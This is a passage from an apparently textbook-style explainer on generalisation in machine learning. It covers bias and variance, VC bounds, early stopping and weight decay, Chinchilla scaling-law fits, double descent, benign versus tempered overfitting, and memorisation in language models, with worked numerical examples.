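$$\mathbb E\big[(y-f_S(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\big(f^*(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_S\big[(f_S(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

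In the example, each of the four labels could have been 0.5 too high or too low, which gives sixteen equally likely training sets. Averaging over all sixteen, and over the three test inputs, gives these values:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.667 | 0.063 | 0.729 |
| Line | 0 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Cubic | 0 | 0.233 | 0.233 |

The sixteen cubics average to exactly the true line, but a researcher has only one of them. At $x=4$, the cubics' values have a variance of 17.25, compared with 0.375 for the lines.

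The two splits look so alike that von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, treat bias as approximation error and variance as estimation error. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, show that this is right for ordinary least squares with a linear model, which covers the three fits above, but not in general. The bias term is the approximation error plus the estimation bias, which is the risk of the average function $\bar f$ minus the risk of the best function in the family. The variance is the rest of the expected estimation error plus the optimisation error.

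The estimation bias can be negative, because an average of functions from a family may not belong to that family. For example, the average of two step functions with one jump each can have two jumps, and so can fit better than any function with one. Brown and Ali fitted decision trees of increasing depth to synthetic data and found that the bias fell to zero after depth six, although even the best possible tree had some error. Zero bias therefore doesn't prove that a family is large enough. The same problem arises with networks of a fixed width, because representing the average of two of them generally takes a wider network.

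Bias and variance can fall together, because the decomposition only adds the two terms, although textbooks often say that they must trade off. In *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, Neal (2019) measured both in networks of increasing width and found that both fell. He traces the popularity of the tradeoff claim in machine learning to a 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues, who wrote that achieving low bias means accepting high variance. He also points out that in their experiments variance fell over much of the range as hidden units were added, which they attributed to convergence problems.

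### Capacity and uniform convergence

Classical learning theory tries to bound estimation error before anyone looks at a test set. Its starting point is a function chosen in advance. With $n$ independent examples, the probability that its training error differs from its true error rate by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$, a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. Training chooses the function afterwards, so we need a bound that covers every candidate. If the family $H$ contains $|H|$ functions, the probability that at least one of them differs by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $|H|$ times as large. Setting $2|H|e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$ equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$, we find that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

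$$|R(f)-\widehat R_S(f)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\quad\text{for every } f \text{ in } H.$$

Theorists call this uniform convergence because it holds for every function in the family at once, including whichever one training selects. For 1,000 functions, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.023. For all $2^{128}$ yes/no functions of 7 bits and 64 examples, it is 0.85, which is useless because guessing at random already gives an error rate of about 0.5.

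Many families are infinite, so the theory needs a measure of capacity that doesn't count functions. The usual one for yes/no labels is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that assign 1 to numbers above some threshold and 0 to the rest have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single number either label but can't assign 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. The 128-unit network from the previous section can label all 128 strings in every possible way, so its VC dimension on those inputs is 128. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, a family has uniform convergence for every training distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and the guarantee gets weaker as the dimension grows.

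This is the theory behind the U-shaped curve of test error. As capacity increases, the lowest achievable training error falls, while the bound on the generalisation gap rises. Their sum is smallest at an intermediate capacity. Structural risk minimisation orders families of functions by capacity and picks the function that minimises this sum. The constant, the line and the cubic trace such a U, with test errors of 0.667, 0.027 and 0.167.

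The bounds are very weak for large networks. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each can compute at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ functions, so the formula above requires about 4.4 billion examples to guarantee a gap below 0.05. Bounds based on the VC dimension also grow with the number of parameters. Neal points out that these are upper bounds, so the gap may be small even when the bound is large. Test error often falls a second time as networks grow past the size at which they fit every example. Low capacity is therefore enough for a small gap, but the theory doesn't show that it is necessary for any particular learning problem.

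### Training curves and remedies

Engineers diagnose underfitting and overfitting by plotting the training error and the validation error as training proceeds. They measure the validation error on held-out examples and use it to make decisions such as when to stop training, so they need a separate test set for the final error estimate.

The four points give a small version of such a plot. We write the curve as the fitted line plus $c$ times a fixed cubic $w(x)$, which takes the values −1, 3, −3 and 1 at the training inputs. The training error is then $5(c+0.2)^2$. At $c=0$ the curve is the fitted line, and at $c=-0.2$ it is the cubic through all four points. Gradient descent from $c=0$, with a step size of 0.05 and all four points used in each step, gives the following:

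| Passes over the data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 0 | −0.1 | −0.15 | −0.175 | −0.2 |
| Training error | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Error against the true line | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.070 | 0.113 | 0.167 |

The training error and the expected error on new noisy labels both fall during the first pass. After that, the training error keeps falling while the expected error rises, which is the usual sign of overfitting. When a model underfits, both errors stay high and close together. The constant, for example, has a training error of 1 and an expected error of 0.917. Noise can also cause a high training error, so a high training error doesn't prove that a model underfits. The true line has a training error of 0.25 on these four points, which is higher than that of the fitted line.

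Early stopping keeps the parameters from the point in training where validation error was lowest, here after one pass. Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, usually $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared parameters, so that large parameters are kept only if they reduce the training error enough to offset the penalty. If we penalise only $c$, the minimum moves to $c=-1/(5+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=5$ this is −0.1, the same value that early stopping gave. Bottou and Bousquet treat the strength of such a penalty as a way of choosing the size of the family, since a strong penalty limits the choice to functions with small parameters.

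The low error at $c=-0.1$ is partly luck. Over all sixteen training sets, a curve halfway between the fitted line and the cubic has an average error of 0.130, which is lower than the cubic's 0.233 but higher than the line's 0.096. Too strong a penalty also causes underfitting. If we also apply weight decay to the slope of the line, the line flattens towards the constant 1.5 as $\lambda$ grows.

More data reduces estimation error but can't make up for a family that is too small. If we measure each of the four inputs ten times and average the labels, the cubic's average error falls from 0.233 to 0.023, while the constant's falls only from 0.729 to 0.673. Enlarging the model reduces approximation error only until the family contains the target, and the larger model may need more data or more regularisation (the general name for remedies such as weight decay and early stopping).

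### The same terms in language models

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, made a similar split for language models. They trained over 400 of them, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses with the formula

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants estimated from the runs.

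$E$ corresponds to the noise. Many different tokens can follow the same text, so even a model that predicted the exact conditional probabilities would have a positive cross-entropy loss. $A/N^\alpha$ corresponds to approximation error, the amount by which the loss of a perfectly trained network with $N$ parameters exceeds $E$. $B/D^\beta$ combines estimation and optimisation error, because a run on $D$ tokens uses only a sample of text and a limited number of steps.

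Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again.

| | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

The original estimates contained optimisation error. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made their optimiser stop too early. The new values fit the reconstructed data better, but some remain uncertain. The standard error of $B$ is 1,293, more than half of the estimate, while that of $E$ is only 0.03.

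To test their conclusions, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the re-estimated constants, its approximation term is 0.081, its data term is 0.075, and its total loss is about 1.97. Gopher, an older model, was trained with the same amount of computation but had four times as many parameters and used about a quarter of the tokens. Its approximation term is lower, at 0.050, but its data term is 0.125, and its total loss is about 1.99. So Gopher was too large for its data, even though its training may have shown no signs of classical overfitting. Chinchilla also answered 67.6% of a broad collection of exam-like questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

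The best balance follows from the formula. Training costs about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so at a fixed cost, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The approximation term then falls by $\alpha$% of itself and the data term rises by $\beta$% of itself. At the optimum these changes cancel:

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^\alpha}=\beta\,\frac{B}{D^\beta}.$$

For Chinchilla, both sides are about 0.028 with the re-estimated constants, and the optimum is around 20 tokens per parameter, as Besiroglu and colleagues found. The original constants implied about 70, which contradicted Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. A derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio hardly changes with the budget when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal. Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language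 Models* (2026) explains that the 20-token rule minimises loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for a small model trained on extra data.

With these constants, $E$ makes up more than nine-tenths of Chinchilla's loss. But $E$ is an extrapolation to infinite $N$ and $D$ that depends on the formula, and nobody has measured the entropy of text directly, so the fit doesn't show that Chinchilla is close to perfect. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports fits to 117 models trained on program code. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gave $E\approx0.22$. A rival formula fitted slightly better, with a mean relative error of 0.82% instead of 1.03%, and implied an irreducible loss of zero. $E$ may also depend on the type of model as well as the text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a higher $E$ for diffusion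 language models, which learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token.

The separation between $N$ and $D$ is also only approximate. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), more flexible regression methods fitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data better than the formula did. Fitting each model size separately gave data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6, whereas the formula assumes a single $\beta$ for all sizes. The formula also has no term that grows with $N$, so it can't represent overfitting caused by too large a model. Leaving out such a term was reasonable for models that rarely saw the same text twice.

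### One pass and repeated passes

When training makes a single pass over the data, the parameters before each step depend only on earlier mini-batches. If the examples are independent draws, the next batch therefore works as a small test set for the network before the update. The training curve is then effectively a test curve, with little visible generalisation gap. Duplicated documents make this test less reliable, as they do for tests on held-out text.

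A network can have a small gap between its training and test losses and still have a large estimation error. The gap compares one function's loss on two sets of examples, whereas estimation error compares that function with the best one in the family. Chinchilla's data term of 0.075 is an estimate of how much unlimited further text could lower its loss, and that reduction would be possible even if its training and test losses were identical.

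From the second pass onwards, the parameters already depend on the examples, so the training loss tends to underestimate the true risk. Repetition can still help, because the optimiser takes more steps and can extract more from each text. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) measured this benefit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, using models with up to 9 billion parameters. With a fixed amount of compute, up to four passes over the same data gave almost the same loss as an equal amount of fresh data. The benefit of further passes shrank, eventually to nothing.

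They described this by replacing $D$ in the scaling formula with an effective number of tokens,

$$D'=U+U\,r\big(1-e^{-k/r}\big),$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $k$ is the number of passes after the first, and $r$ is a fitted constant of about 15. If $U$ is 100 billion, four passes ($k=3$) are worth about 370 billion fresh tokens, nearly the full 400 billion. Forty passes are worth only about 1.5 trillion instead of 4 trillion, and no number of passes is worth more than about 1.6 trillion. The formula levels off but never turns upwards, so it leaves out the case in which repetition makes the model worse, as it did in the four-point example after the first pass.

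Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fixing the amount of text and letting computation grow. With the usual settings, adding passes or parameters eventually led to overfitting. The best weight decay was about 30 times the customary value, and with proper tuning the loss fell steadily as the models got larger. The customary value suits a single pass over plentiful text but can be far too weak when the text is repeated many times. The researchers lowered the loss further by averaging the predictions of several independently trained models, as the bias-variance decomposition would suggest, since averaging removes part of the variation between runs. They estimated that, with only 200 million tokens of text, their best combination of methods could match the baseline using about a fifth of the data.

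## Why can a network fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well?

A function can fit every noisy label and still predict well between the training inputs, even though the cubic in the four-point example predicted badly there. The fitted line $0.3+0.8x$ misses the four labels by 0.2, −0.6, 0.6 and −0.2. Suppose we add a ReLU bump of that height at each training input, with a half-width of 0.01. The new function fits all four labels, but away from the bumps it is still the line. At the three in-between points its squared error is 0.027, compared with 0.167 for the cubic.

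So some perfect fits predict well and others predict badly, and we need a reason to expect training to return a good one.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained four networks on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10: small versions of the image-recognition networks Inception and AlexNet, and two plain feedforward networks with hidden layers of 512 units. Then they replaced every label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. The table gives error rates in percent, where guessing among the ten classes gives 90%.

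| Network | Parameters | Test error, true labels, regularisers on | Test error, true labels, regularisers off | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 10.95 | 14.25 | 0 | 90.22 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 18.78 | 23.93 | 0.18 | 90.14 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 46.65 | 47.61 | 0 | 89.52 |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.61 | 49.49 | 0.66 | 89.39 |

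The regularisers were weight decay and, for Inception and AlexNet, random cropping of the images. Without them, all four networks had zero training error on the true labels, and their test errors rose by about five percentage points at most. The choice of network affected test error far more. Inception without regularisers made less than a third as many test errors as the three-layer network with weight decay.

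Regularisers had a larger effect on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. When Zhang and colleagues turned off all the regularisers, the test error of a bigger Inception network rose from 22% to 40%, still well below the 99.9% expected from random guessing. The same network learned 95% of a million random training labels without retuning.

They also randomised only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks still fitted every label, right or wrong, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as they randomised more of them. A network can therefore memorise many wrong labels and still classify many new photographs correctly.

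### Why small capacity can't be the explanation

Uniform convergence bounds depend on the family of functions and the number of examples, and they hold for every training distribution. Without regularisers, Inception has a generalisation gap of about 14 percentage points on true labels and 90 on random ones. The family and the number of examples are the same in both cases, so a bound that holds for both must allow a gap of 90 points, which makes it too loose to be useful for the true labels.

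The *effective capacity* of a method is the capacity of the set of functions its optimiser can actually return. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that it may be smaller than the capacity of the whole family, but it was still large in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, who ran gradient descent with the same settings on both sets of labels. Their random labels weren't chosen to be easy to fit, so the optimiser must be able to reach a fit for nearly any labelling of those photographs.

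The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit the random labels, so the argument doesn't cover that combination. Inception and the plain networks fit the random labels with weight decay.

A related proposal is *uniform stability*, which measures the most the loss can change when one training example is replaced. Zhang and colleagues point out that this too depends only on the algorithm, not on the labels. An explanation must depend on the labels, or on the particular function that training returned for them, to tell the two cases apart.

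### The smallest weights that fit

Even linear regression has many perfect fits when there are more weights than examples, and we can work out by hand which of them training finds. Let the prediction be $w\cdot x=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and take a single training example, $x=(1,2)$ with $y=5$. The weights $(1,2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(5,0)$ all fit it perfectly, but on the input $(2,-1)$ they predict 0, 5 and 10.

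The gradient of the squared error is $2(w\cdot x-5)\,x$, which is a multiple of $x$. If gradient descent starts at $(0,0)$, the weights therefore stay on the line $c\,(1,2)$, and the only point on that line that fits the data has $c=1$. With a step size of 0.05, $c$ takes the values 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, halving the distance to 1 each time.

The vector $(2,-1)$ is perpendicular to $(1,2)$, so adding any multiple of it to the weights does not change the training prediction. Every perfect fit has the form $(1,2)+t\,(2,-1)$, and by Pythagoras its squared length is $5+5t^2$, which is smallest at $t=0$. Gradient descent from zero thus returns the shortest weight vector that fits, known as the *minimum-norm solution*. Starting at $(2,-1)$ instead would lead to $(3,1)$, because no step changes $t$.

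The same argument works for $n$ examples. Let the rows of the matrix $X$ be the training inputs, and assume that none of them is a combination of the others. Every gradient step adds a combination of the inputs, so the final weights are $X^\top\alpha$ for some $\alpha$. A perfect fit then requires $XX^\top\alpha=y$, which has exactly one solution, and the weights are

$$\hat w=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y.$$

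Zhang and colleagues solved a system of this kind for the handwritten digits in MNIST and got a test error of 1.2% with no regularisation. When they first passed the images through a wavelet transform, the error fell to 0.6%, although the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. So choosing the smallest norm gives one fit for a given set of features, but we can't tell which features will generalise by comparing norms.

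### Why the error peaks and then falls

Suppose the true weights are $(1,2)$ and we add a second example, $x=(1,2.1)$. Its correct label is 5.2, but we measure it as 5.3. We fit the two examples with one weight, then two, then three. The third weight multiplies an irrelevant feature that is 1 for the first example, −1 for the second, and 1 or −1 for the new input.

| Weights used | Fitted values | Prediction at $(2,-1)$, where the true value is 0 |
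|---|---|---|
| $w_2$ only | 2.51 | −2.51 |
| $w_1,w_2$ | −1, 3 | −5 |
| $w_1,w_2,w_3$ | 0.99, 2.03, −0.05 | −0.10 or 0.00 |

With two weights, only one fit is perfect. The two inputs are nearly parallel, so the weights have to change a lot to match a slightly larger difference between the labels. A measurement error of 0.1 moves the weights from $(1,2)$ to $(-1,3)$. With three weights, infinitely many fits are perfect. The one with the shortest weight vector uses $w_3$ to fit almost the whole error, which lowers the first prediction by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.05. This hardly changes the prediction for the new input.

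To see the average behaviour, let the features be independent standard normal variables and let the labels be pure noise with variance 1, so that the right prediction is always zero. With $n$ examples and $p$ weights, the mean squared prediction on a new input is

$$\frac{p}{n-p-1}\ \text{ if } p\le n-2,\qquad \frac{n}{p-n-1}\ \text{ if } p\ge n+2,$$

and it is infinite in between. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculated the error of linear models with inputs of this type. For 20 examples the formula gives:

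| Weights | 5 | 10 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 40 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error due to noise | 0.36 | 1.11 | 18 | ∞ | 20 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Up to 20 weights, each added weight lets the noise distort the fit in another way. Beyond 20, extra features make the training inputs longer and closer to perpendicular, so smaller weights can reproduce the noise. If the labels also contained a signal, the curve could also fall at first, because the first few weights would reduce approximation error. *Double descent* refers to a curve that falls, rises to a peak and falls again.

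More data can increase a model's error by bringing the number of examples close to the number of weights. With 22 weights, the error due to noise is 0.91 for 10 examples, rises to 20 for 20 examples and falls to 1.05 for 44. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines this effect by fixing the number of weights and varying the number of examples.

But the minimum-norm solution also loses signal. When all features have the same variance, it recovers on average only a fraction $n/p$ of the squared length of the true weights. With 20 examples and 1,000 weights, the noise adds almost no error, but the solution loses 98% of the signal. For a model to fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well, its features must differ in variance.

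### Double descent in neural networks

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named this phenomenon double descent. They used two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer, so training the second layer was linear regression. On 10,000 MNIST digits, the test error peaked at 10,000 random features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell below that of any smaller model. The norm of the weights also peaked at 10,000 features. Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to larger models having more ways to fit the data, some with smaller norms. When they fitted ten points with random ReLU features, the scaled norm was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 features looked much smoother.

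Belkin and colleagues also trained all the weights of networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. Each digit has ten target outputs, so a perfect fit should need about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units, and the peak in test error appeared there. Nobody has proved that gradient descent minimises a norm in such networks in general. They describe the empirical evidence that it does as significant and the theoretical evidence as partial.

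Larger networks behave similarly. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet18s, a standard type of image network, on CIFAR-10 after giving 15% of the images a wrong label. As they widened the network, its test error fell, rose around the width at which it could just fit the training set, and fell again. Without wrong labels, the test error levelled off around that width on CIFAR-10 instead of peaking, but it still peaked on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

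Training time had a similar effect. In a large network trained on noisy labels, the test error fell, rose as the training error approached zero, and then fell again. Medium-sized networks that could barely fit the data only got worse after the first minimum, as in the four-point example. This led Nakkiran and colleagues to measure the complexity of the whole training procedure $T$ by the largest number of examples it can fit:

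$$\mathrm{EMC}(T)=\max\{n:\ \text{the average training error of } T \text{ on } n \text{ examples is at most } \varepsilon\}.$$

"Deep Double Descent" defines the *effective model complexity* (EMC) of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with an average training error of at most $\varepsilon$, which the paper sets to 0.1. EMC grows with training time as well as width. The paper hypothesizes that making the procedure more complex reduces the test error, except when the EMC is close to the number of training examples, where it may reduce or increase the error. The paper gives no formal rule for what counts as close, so the hypothesis is hard to refute. It does correctly predict that extra data can make test performance worse. For some sizes of translation model, training on 18,000 sentences gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000.

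Engineers seldom see the peak because early stopping and other regularisation remove or flatten it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models.

### When a perfect fit is harmless in linear regression

A small change to the regression example keeps the signal and still hides the noise. Suppose we have 100 examples with one useful feature $s$ of variance 1 and 10,000 irrelevant features of variance 0.0001 each. The labels are $y=\beta s+\varepsilon$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The irrelevant features of each example form a vector of length about 1, and the vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. To correct a residual of size $r$ on one example, the fit can add $r$ times that example's vector to the irrelevant weights, at a cost of about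 $r^2$ in squared norm. The minimum-norm solution therefore chooses the weight $w_s$ on the useful feature to minimise approximately

$$w_s^2+\sum_{i=1}^{100}(y_i-w_ss_i)^2.$$

This is ordinary least squares with a little weight decay, which shrinks $\beta$ by about 1%. The noise in $w_s$ adds roughly $\sigma^2/100$ to the squared error on a new input. Each stored residual is also multiplied by the dot product of two nearly perpendicular vectors, which is typically about 0.01 in size, so a hundred residuals together add about another $\sigma^2/100$. The model reproduces every wrong label, but the noise raises its squared error on new inputs by only about 2% of the noise variance.

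Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, found the general condition. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). After removing the $k$ largest, we can measure how many comparable directions remain in two ways:

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

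If $m$ equal variances remain, both equal $m$. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k\ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant. Under their assumptions, and provided $k^*$ is a small enough fraction of $n$, the error due to noise is, up to constant factors,

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

The strong directions, which carry the signal, must be few compared with the number of examples, and there must be very many weak directions to absorb the noise. In our example $k^*=1$ and $R_1=10{,}000$, so the bracket is $0.01+0.01$, the same 2%. The signal survives if $r_0/n$ is also small, meaning that the total variance of the inputs, divided by the variance along the strongest direction, is small compared with $n$. Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of problems benign if all three ratios, $r_0/n$, $k^*/n$ and $n/R_{k^*}$, tend to zero as $n$ grows.

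These requirements are hard to meet together, because there must be many weak directions but their variances must add up to little. Few fixed, infinite lists of variances meet both. If $\lambda_k=k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, a perfect fit is benign only when $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$. Many more patterns qualify if the number of dimensions can grow faster than the number of examples. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are built from independent components without heavy tails and that training returns the minimum-norm solution. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that for other norms, such as the sum of absolute weights, the result can differ greatly between Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs.

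### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Overfitting in real networks is usually worse than benign. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by how their expected risk behaves as the number of examples grows without limit. $R^*$ is the lowest risk any function can achieve.

| Type | Limit of the risk | A method that fits every noisy label this way |
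|---|---|---|
| Benign | $R^*$ | Averaging nearby labels, with weights that become infinite at the training inputs |
| Tempered | Above $R^*$ but finite (in classification, below the error of guessing) | Joining neighbouring points with straight lines |
| Catastrophic | Infinite (in classification, the error of guessing) | A polynomial with just enough coefficients |

We can check the tempered case by hand. With many examples, the target hardly changes between two neighbouring inputs, so the error comes from the noise in their labels. At a fraction $u$ of the way from one input to the other, the interpolated noise has variance $\big((1-u)^2+u^2\big)\sigma^2$, which averages $\tfrac23\sigma^2$ over $u$. More data moves the points closer together but doesn't reduce this average, because each prediction still depends on only two labels.

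Mallinar and colleagues studied kernel regression, which is minimum-norm linear regression on a possibly infinite list of features. If the variances of the features fall off as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, and there is no regularisation, the error on noisy test labels tends to $\alpha\sigma^2$ as the training set grows. This exceeds the unavoidable error, $\sigma^2$, by $(\alpha-1)\sigma^2$. For the kernel that describes very wide ReLU networks under certain training conditions, $\alpha=(d+1)/d$ on $d$-dimensional data, so the excess is $\sigma^2/d$ and memorising noise does less harm in high dimensions. Their derivation uses approximations from statistical physics, and they caution that one of its assumptions needs checking for each kernel. For a one-dimensional kernel whose fits approach straight-line interpolation, the derivation gives an excess of $\sigma^2$, but direct calculation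 gives $\tfrac23\sigma^2$.

They also trained networks to fit a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) perfectly after flipping a fraction of the labels. The error on correctly labelled test images rose with the fraction flipped, and it levelled off above zero as the training set grew. In several experiments, the limiting error was close to the fraction of flipped labels. Copying the label of the nearest training example would give a similar result, because the copied label would be wrong about as often as labels were flipped.

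When Mallinar and colleagues stopped training early, their networks came close to zero test error on a two-class set of house-number digits, despite the flipped labels. In a regression experiment, the test error almost reached its minimum while the network was learning the signal, then rose as the network began to fit the noise. So these networks predicted well despite memorising the noise, but would have predicted better without memorising it. All the datasets were of moderate size, and the researchers leave open whether fully fitted networks are benign or catastrophic on some tasks.

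The finding is compatible with Bartlett and colleagues' theorem because the two concern different settings. Results on benign overfitting mostly assume that the dimension of the problem is large compared with the number of examples, whereas Mallinar and colleagues hold the dimension fixed and let the number of examples grow. Collecting more photographs is closer to Mallinar and colleagues' setting.

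### Two challenges to the story

Whether double descent contradicts the classical U-shaped curve depends on how complexity is measured. Belkin and colleagues also found double descent with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They added leaves until a single tree could fit the data, then added more trees. Adding leaves makes a tree more flexible, while averaging makes the prediction smoother, so it is doubtful that both belong on one scale of complexity. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth et al., 2023) recovers the U-shape for several non-neural methods by measuring complexity differently.

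The pure-noise regression shows how this can work. Suppose we measure complexity by how strongly predictions on new inputs depend on the training labels. By that measure, with 20 examples, the 100-weight solution is about as complex as a 4-weight one, and going from 22 weights to 100 makes the model simpler. If we plot error against this measure, the second descent therefore runs back toward lower complexity. I find this a convincing objection to counting parameters, but the measure is so close to the variance itself that an engineer can't use it to decide in advance how large a model to build. A result about non-neural methods also doesn't establish the right measure for deep networks.

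Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, accepts the phenomena and denies that they are special to deep learning. One of his examples is a polynomial of degree 150, fitted by minimising the data error plus a penalty such as

$$\sum_j\gamma^jw_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1,$$

which makes higher powers more expensive. The polynomial follows simple data with a simple curve, but it can also pass through pure noise, because the penalty discourages high powers without forbidding them. An earlier demonstration on the blog Windows on Theory, in *Deep Double Descent* (2019), needed no such penalty: a polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, hit every training point and stayed close to the true curve.

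Wilson also fitted CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, a method that puts a probability distribution over functions and updates it on the data. As he altered more labels, the Gaussian process still fitted them all, but its test error rose gradually, as Zhang and colleagues had found for networks. He also reproduced double descent in a linear model and traced the first reports of it to 1989 work by Manfred Opper and others.

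These reproductions show that a model without layers or learned features can fit noise perfectly and still predict well, but not that networks do so for the same reason. Wilson chose the polynomial's penalty, and its formula shows which functions it favours, whereas no one specified a corresponding bias for a network trained without regularisers. He argues that networks are biased towards compressible functions and that an older kind of error bound, which is tighter for such functions, covers all these cases. He also grants that deep learning is distinctive in other ways, such as learning its own features.

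### Memorisation in language models

Unlike the networks above, a large language model trained once on a huge text can't fit its training data perfectly. One reason is that the same words often have different continuations, so the model could predict every next token with certainty only if each context were long enough to be unique.

Limited storage also restricts how much noise a model can memorize. In the re-estimated scaling law for Chinchilla, the unpredictable part of text is about 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits, per token. The model's 1.4 trillion training tokens would then contain about 3.7 trillion unpredictable bits. Its 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, hold 1.1 trillion bits, less than a third of that, and they have to encode grammar and facts as well. The estimate of 3.7 trillion bits depends on an extrapolated constant, and 1.1 trillion bits is an upper limit on storage, so the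 amount a model stores could be much lower. Wilson also notes that language models often don't have more parameters than data.

A network can still store many individual passages within this limit. At 2.6 bits per token, 1,000 tokens of ordinary text contain about 2,600 bits, which about 160 parameters can hold. Storing such a passage need not harm other predictions, for the same reason that the narrow bumps did not harm the line. The stored continuation affects predictions only after the words that precede it in the passage, and few other documents contain those words.

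Whether memorising a passage improves prediction depends on how often it recurs. A software licence appears on thousands of web pages, so a model that has stored it will also predict new documents better. Storing a ten-digit phone number that appears on only one page lowers the training loss but leaves the true risk practically unchanged. A model that can only guess incurs a loss of 2.3 units on each random digit, so storing all ten lowers the total training loss by 23. This memorisation doesn't show up in the average test loss, but a person who types in the words that precede the number may get the number back.

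## Which of the fitting functions does training choose?

Many networks that fit every training label, including wrong ones, still predict new inputs well, so training must produce some fitting functions far more often than others. This inductive bias could come from the architecture (the layers, their sizes and the activation), if most parameter settings that fit the data compute similar functions. It could also come from the optimiser, if gradient descent reaches unusual settings among those that fit. To distinguish these explanations, researchers keep the architecture but guess parameter settings at random instead of using gradient descent.

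### The prior over functions

Suppose we draw all the parameters of an untrained network at random, for instance from a normal distribution. The prior $P(f)$ is the probability that the network then computes the function $f$:

$$P(f)=\Pr_\theta\,[\,f_\theta=f\,].$$

We can calculate $P(f)$ exactly for a single unit with two binary inputs, which outputs 1 if $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b>0$ and 0 otherwise. We draw the three parameters independently from a standard normal distribution. The settings that compute a given function $f$ form a cone in parameter space, and $P(f)$ is the fraction of a sphere around the origin that lies inside the cone.

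| Function of two bits | $P(f)$ | Uniform choice among all 16 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 27.7% | 6.25% |
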